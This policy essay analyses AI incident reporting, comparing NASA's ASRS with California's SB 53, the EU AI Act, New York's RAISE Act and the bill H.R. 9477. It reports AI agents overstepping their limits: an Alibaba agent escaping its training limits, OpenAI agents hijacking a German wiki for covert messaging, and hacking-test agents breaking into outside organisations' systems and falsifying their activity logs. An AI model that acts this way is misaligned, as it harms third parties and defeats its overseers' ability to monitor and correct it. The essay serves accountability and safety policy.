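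A legislature could go further and keep safety reports out of court. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's argument that the EU should separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. However, broad legal protection might hide the kind of evidence that emerged in the social media cases. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, compared documents from American lawsuits with the risk disclosures that Meta and TikTok made under EU law. It found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their internal data.

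This objection is the hardest to answer. A neutral recipient can delete names from its own copy of a report, but the company keeps the original, and aviation's waiver doesn't cover private lawsuits either.

### Too few developers to hide among

Removing a name protects someone only if many others could have written the same report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, recommends leaving out narrative text and using categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. Because there are only a few leading AI developers, these categories would have to be very broad.

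Details in a report with no names could identify an AI developer more easily than a pilot, because there are far fewer developers. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, counts 618,707 certified pilots in the United States. ASRS analysts record the month, location and type of aircraft for each event. Suppose each of these details independently fits one pilot in ten. All three together would then fit about 619 pilots. If there are eight leading AI developers, and each comparable detail about an AI incident fits half of them, a far more forgiving assumption, three details would fit only one developer.

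| Details in the report | Pilots who fit | Developers who fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 618,707 | 8 |
| Type of aircraft, or type of AI system | 61,871 | 4 |
| Also the location, or the kind of test | 6,187 | 2 |
| Also the month | 619 | 1 |

The fractions are invented, and real details overlap, but the result doesn't depend much on them. Many certified pilots rarely fly, but the same three details would still leave about 100 of the 99,980 people Connell lists as working commercial and airline pilots. For the developers, even two details are too many, because a journalist choosing between the last two companies has an even chance of guessing right, and staff at the company that didn't file can tell at once that the other one did.

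People other than developers could report incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a system that takes reports from downstream users as well as developers, and gives ASRS as an example of how confidentiality encourages people to file. Once a model is released and thousands of businesses use it for customer service, one of them can report a failure and name the model without revealing which business it is.

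Confidentiality alone doesn't protect an employee who reports a failure inside a developer's own laboratory. The employee would also need legal protection from retaliation. A large workforce would offer some cover, but perhaps only a dozen people worked on the test in question, and the employer can check who opened the files. A published account detailed enough to be useful would also very likely identify the company. The organization receiving the report could publish only a recommended safeguard, but readers would then have to trust that the safeguard addresses a real failure.

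### Harms without an event

A report to NASA normally describes something that happened at a particular time and place, to people who noticed it. Editors of the AI Incident Database find that many AI harms lack at least one of these. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and also when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family.

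A related problem is that when millions of people use a chatbot, even a small error rate affects thousands of them in nearly the same way. The database files events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms as "variants" under an incident it already holds.

Reporting systems work worst when no single person can see the harm. It took an experiment, Project Mercury, to show that Facebook made people slightly lonelier. A user who feels slightly lonelier than they otherwise would can't tell that Facebook is the reason, so they have nothing to report. The same would be true of a chatbot that made its users a little more dependent on it or slightly shifted their political opinions.

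Companies disclose few harms of this kind. Allmendinger and colleagues sorted incidents by type of risk and checked whether the company had mentioned that type in its securities filings. The filings mentioned the relevant type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of what the study calls social system harms, which include damage to public information and democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and neither the company's previous filing nor its next one mentioned that type of risk. Securities law only requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so the filings are a poor measure of what companies would tell a safety body. But the difference suggests that companies keep a closer watch on failures that cost them money.

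The objection can be overstated, because slow-building problems sometimes surface in distinct events. Connell lists fatigue and overreliance on automation among the top ten safety issues that ASRS analysts had identified. Analysts can see such a pattern when pilots describe moments when they trusted the autopilot too much, even if no pilot proves that automation is eroding flying skills in general. Similarly, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children and has categories for compulsive use and dependency. But such cases reach a database only after somebody notices them and a journalist or court takes an interest, so they can't show how common dependency is.

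The best reply is to start with clearly defined events, such as the security incidents that McGregor recommends. SAFE made the same choice. A break-in has a time, a victim and usually a log, so the objection largely disappears. It still applies to bias, manipulation and mild dependence, and a government that wants to know about these will need surveys, audits and experiments. Governments could broaden the system once they have the staff and experience, but they may never do so, since the harms left out are also the ones that companies have the least reason to raise.

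### What outsiders can see

Flores also objected in CircleID that air traffic controllers can see many errors on radar without anyone reporting them, whereas the public learns about an AI developer's failures when the developer chooses to disclose them. He asked what leverage a system that relies on voluntary evidence would have.

The immunity a pilot gets by filing with NASA is worth *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance that the FAA would learn about the violation in some other way and *F* is what the penalty would cost the pilot. With a 30% chance of detection and a suspension that costs $10,000 in lost pay, filing is worth $3,000 on average. For a failure that appears only in an AI developer's logs, *p* is close to zero, so immunity is worth almost nothing however large the penalty, and the report itself could lead to a lawsuit.

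Flores's examples are less one-sided than his conclusion. He describes an agent at Alibaba, called ROME, that escaped its limits during training. A firewall detected it, but the team at first took the alarm for an ordinary security problem, and linked it to their agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps to the training records. He also notes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models five days before OpenAI disclosed it. The victim's security staff played the role that a radar operator plays in aviation.

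*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes collecting reports from the people and organisations that deal with an agent. Developers need such reports because their own monitoring misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

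Other failures may be known only to the company's staff, such as a model deceiving its testers or revealing a dangerous ability before release. An investigator who heard about such a failure later might find no evidence, since many developers and deployers delete interaction logs to save storage or protect privacy, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025).

For these internal failures, the objection applies to companies but is weaker for their employees. Many pilots file reports with ASRS even when they have broken no rule and don't need the waiver. Engineers might do the same if they had somewhere to file and their employer couldn't punish them for it.

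### Errors without a rulebook

When a controller assigns a pilot an altitude below the safe minimum, everyone can see that somebody made a mistake. AI developers often have no such number to check against. Aviation software must also meet a standard, DO-178C, that requires its makers to document their work throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and Sonsayar, 2025) contrasts this with AI systems, which it argues may gain unforeseen abilities, pose risks while still in development, or be used in unpredictable ways.

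Sidhu and colleagues find that official definitions differ on whether an event that harmed nobody counts as an incident, and they list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. The AI Incident Database has several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry, so an analyst who wants to know whether a type of failure is becoming more common may have no consistent category to count.

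However, aviation's procedures came partly from its incident reports, as with the 1981 rule against non-essential talk in the cockpit. Connell describes ASRS as a system for generating hypotheses and picking up weak signals. Its analysts identified drones as an emerging safety issue in 2009, when drones were still new to civilian airspace, and ASRS had received more than 300 reports about them by 2017.

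A thorough investigation can also make up for missing standards. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official investigators published detailed findings. The researcher Macrae used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk, according to Richards and colleagues. Most incidents in the AI Incident Database have had no such investigation, so the lack of investigators may limit learning more than the lack of standards.

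The lack of standards is a bigger problem for just culture, which depends on telling honest mistakes from gross negligence. If there was no accepted practice for giving an agent internet access during a test, it is hard to say what an engineer who did so should have known from training and experience.

Courts would not have to wait for the AI industry to agree on a standard of care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer could likewise be at fault for omitting a cheap precaution that its competitors also omit. That gives injured people a remedy, but an engineer deciding whether to report a mistake would have little idea whether a court would consider it negligent.

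## Can confidential reports be combined with public accountability?

Aviation combines confidential reports with public accountability by using separate channels. Airlines must report accidents, which official investigators examine before publishing their findings. A pilot who narrowly avoids an accident can report the near miss in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Because ASRS excludes accidents, its confidentiality never hides a crash from the public. Lawmakers dealing with AI have mostly required companies to report serious incidents, but kept most of the information in those reports from the public.

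### Why one system seldom does both

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined how nine American industries report incidents: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe any reporting system by seven design choices. The last column applies their scheme to ASRS.

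| Choice | Options | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Aviation workers to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Everything short of an accident |
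| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts, and a public selection |

A hazard here is a dangerous condition inside a system, and it becomes a "situation" once the system meets the outside world.

Wei and Heim found that systems that aim for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually call for opposite choices. If a regulator fines companies for mistakes they report voluntarily, the reports will stop. Wei and Heim suggest building several systems with one goal each. A government could, for example, run a voluntary exchange for industry and a separate channel through which citizens' complaints lead to audits.

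In the nine industries, regulators usually receive the reports that companies must file. Bodies without regulatory power tend to run the systems meant for learning, partly because people trust them more than regulators. A regulator may also prefer not to collect reports that make it look bad. But regulators are better placed to handle complaints from the public, since they can order a company to fix its product.

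Compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm, such as a death or serious injury, and it works poorly when the threshold is vague. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that exploited unclear rules on which defect documents they had to hand over. One denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled cars because of it. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies stayed silent even when the thief had also taken the key.

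A high threshold also excludes most of the incidents people could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They therefore want voluntary channels alongside mandatory ones, and they note that researchers widely agree nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss.

ASRS may not be the right voluntary channel to copy. Only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined NASA's similar scheme for railways, and some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers might be even harder to recruit, because they compete over technical secrets and have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes.

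Wei and Heim did not weigh the drawbacks of reporting against its benefits. The rarity of systems with two goals shows that designers avoid them, but it doesn't prove that such systems fail. Still, the FAA tried in 1975 to get pilots it could punish to report their own mistakes, and the attempt failed, as their argument would lead us to expect.

### The duties in law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report incidents, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

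| | SB 53 (California) | AI Act, Article 55 (EU) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | A "critical safety incident", much as in California |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | 72 hours |
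| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety agency in an emergency | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law; officials may share it within government | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Broadly as in California |
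| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | Nothing automatically | Broadly as in California |

California's trigger is narrow. The law firm O’Melveny lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
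- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

SB 53 covers few near misses because only its deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. However, anyone may report an incident to the state, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the law protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing these risks.

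The state can act on the reports it receives, and the attorney general enforces the fines. Outsiders will learn much less. The law firm Goodwin (2025) says the yearly summary will combine the incidents and leave out names. There are so few developers that officials may have to make the summary very vague to avoid identifying them.

New York's law has a shorter deadline and requires more detail about developers' safety plans, but METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, describes it as otherwise quite similar to California's.

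In the EU, a voluntary code of practice interprets reporting "without undue delay" as within five days for a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protection is much weaker than the FAA's ban on using reports as evidence. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists stronger powers the office can use afterwards, including a request to withdraw a model.

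An early European case shows how little outsiders can check. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson later said that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether the company met the deadline, which is defined only as "without undue delay".

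### H.R. 9477

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), a bill in Congress, would make developers report much more and bar officials from punishing them over what they reported. Developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce once they know or reasonably believe that a listed event has occurred. These events include models trying to evade human oversight or gain unauthorised access, thefts of model weights, and dangerous model abilities in hacking or weapons design. The Secretary would decide which models and developers the duty covers.

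One clause covers near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. If a model gave someone usable instructions for a weapon, and nothing happened only because that person was curious, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own safeguards had stopped the harm, this clause would not apply, and useful information about what worked might go unreported.

H.R. 9477 would give reports broader protection than anything in aviation. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case, or obtain it through discovery, except to enforce the reporting duty. The FAA's ban has exceptions for crimes and accidents, and the bill has neither. The protection would also cover material that a company creates solely to prepare its report, but not logs that it already had. A plaintiff could still prove a case from independent evidence.

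But a plaintiff can sue only over an incident they know about. The bill would exempt the reports from federal and state disclosure laws, and outside the executive branch it provides only for telling certain leaders and committee chairs in Congress. It would also bar any government from using the information to "regulate" the company that supplied it. An exception for preventing risks to public safety might let a government base a new rule on the reports, as has happened with reports to NASA, but a company could dispute how far that exception goes.

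Under the bill, a company that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, but its report of its own mistake could not be used to punish it for that mistake. This is a plausible way to make compulsory reports candid, but the public would learn almost nothing. LegiScan (2026) lists one Republican sponsor and a referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in June.

### The incidents of July 2026

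These rules can be checked against two sets of incidents that became public in July 2026. In both, AI models being tested for hacking ability reached the systems of organisations not involved in the tests.

Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems in the week of 13 July. It stopped the intrusion, told law enforcement and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company could tell that an AI agent had carried out the attack but not whose model the agent used.

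OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected their own agents to the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face and disclosed its involvement publicly on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already begun containing it.

Five weeks later OpenAI published a less flattering chronology in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By its account, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, when they should not have been able to do either. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance of this, and the tests resumed.

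OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests that day and by 24 July had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified its testing partner and tried to reach the three affected organisations. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents. In the most serious case, a model had gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of the organisation's data.

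#### Under the rules of ASRS

Reporting to ASRS is voluntary, so under its rules neither company would have had to tell anyone. Those rules would have been most useful in late May, when an OpenAI engineer who saw the agents reach the internet could have told a neutral body. That body would have removed the engineer's name and could have warned other developers about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

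The break-in itself would be a poor fit for a system like NASA's, which doesn't keep reports of crimes or accidents confidential. If AI's definition of an accident included unauthorised entry into a stranger's system, the July reports would have lost their confidentiality. A public investigation would then be needed, but AI has no equivalent of the NTSB to run one. If the definition required an injury, as California's mostly does, the reports would have stayed confidential, and the public might have read only an account without names.

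#### Under SAFE

The draft of SAFE did not appear until August, but its deadlines would have been easy to meet. If they ran from the day each company identified its own models' role, OpenAI would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 24 July and Anthropic by 30 July. Their preliminary public reports would have been due on 19 and 23 August, and both companies went public weeks before those dates.

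SAFE would have added a duty to preserve the records and a group of analysts to compare the two cases. It would have protected the first reports from publication but not from a court. It is less clear what SAFE would have required in late May, because the agents had reached the internet but, as far as OpenAI's chronology shows, had not yet entered another organisation's system.

#### Under SB 53

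California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its incident. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official of the state's emergency office said that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Nobody had died or been injured. The agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which is similar to the deception that SB 53 covers, but they did so during an evaluation, and the law requires reports only of deception outside evaluations. The state therefore had no report to keep confidential or summarise for the public. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee.

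The AI Act may have a similar gap, since Article 55 applies once a developer puts a model on the market, and OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as internal. H.R. 9477 would probably have required a report. It might have been due in early June, seven days after the first sightings, if what one team had seen counted as known to the company.

California's attorney general has since announced an investigation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report that Wei helped write, Ziosi (2026) also urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

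### Should the public see the reports?

Companies that must report their failures have a reason to prevent them. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's study of laws that required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, and complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole for encrypted data. An attorney general can take a company to court, so these results support enforceable reporting. They are weaker evidence that the public also needs to read the reports.

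People who have been harmed have a more obvious need for information. An organisation that doesn't know someone broke into its systems won't know to change its passwords or seek compensation. Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, but a confidential report to NASA or Commerce would not by itself have informed them. A duty to notify victims, which SAFE's draft includes, would meet this need without wider publication.

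Publication also lets outsiders check a company's account. The Midas Project, a watchdog, compared OpenAI's public commitments with its latest releases and said the company had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the complaint in September. The watchdog could make this complaint only because California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans.

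Access that a company grants voluntarily is a weaker check than an official aviation accident investigation, where the investigator does not need the airline's permission to ask what its managers knew. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the July incident, but the groups agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed it. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, so it left out the warning signs of late May.

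The usual argument for confidentiality is that publicity and punishment discourage reporting, especially of near misses, which a company can often keep to itself. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Mandatory reporting would not help much if companies responded by keeping fewer records.

Anthropic's conduct is some evidence against this reply. It disclosed incidents that the victims had missed, with no promise of immunity, and wrote of a "blameless postmortem culture". But it did so nine days after a competitor's disclosure, when journalists and legislators were already asking about such tests, and few near misses are disclosed amid that much attention. OpenAI's public statement also led Anthropic to find its own failures within three days, faster than most confidential systems could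 have. An alert that didn't name OpenAI might have prompted the same search, though probably with less urgency.

The reply is strongest for events like the late May sightings, which another developer might have learned of sooner if an engineer could have reported them safely. It gives little reason to keep a break-in secret once a company has found it, because by then the victim needs to know and the company should be held accountable for its mistake.
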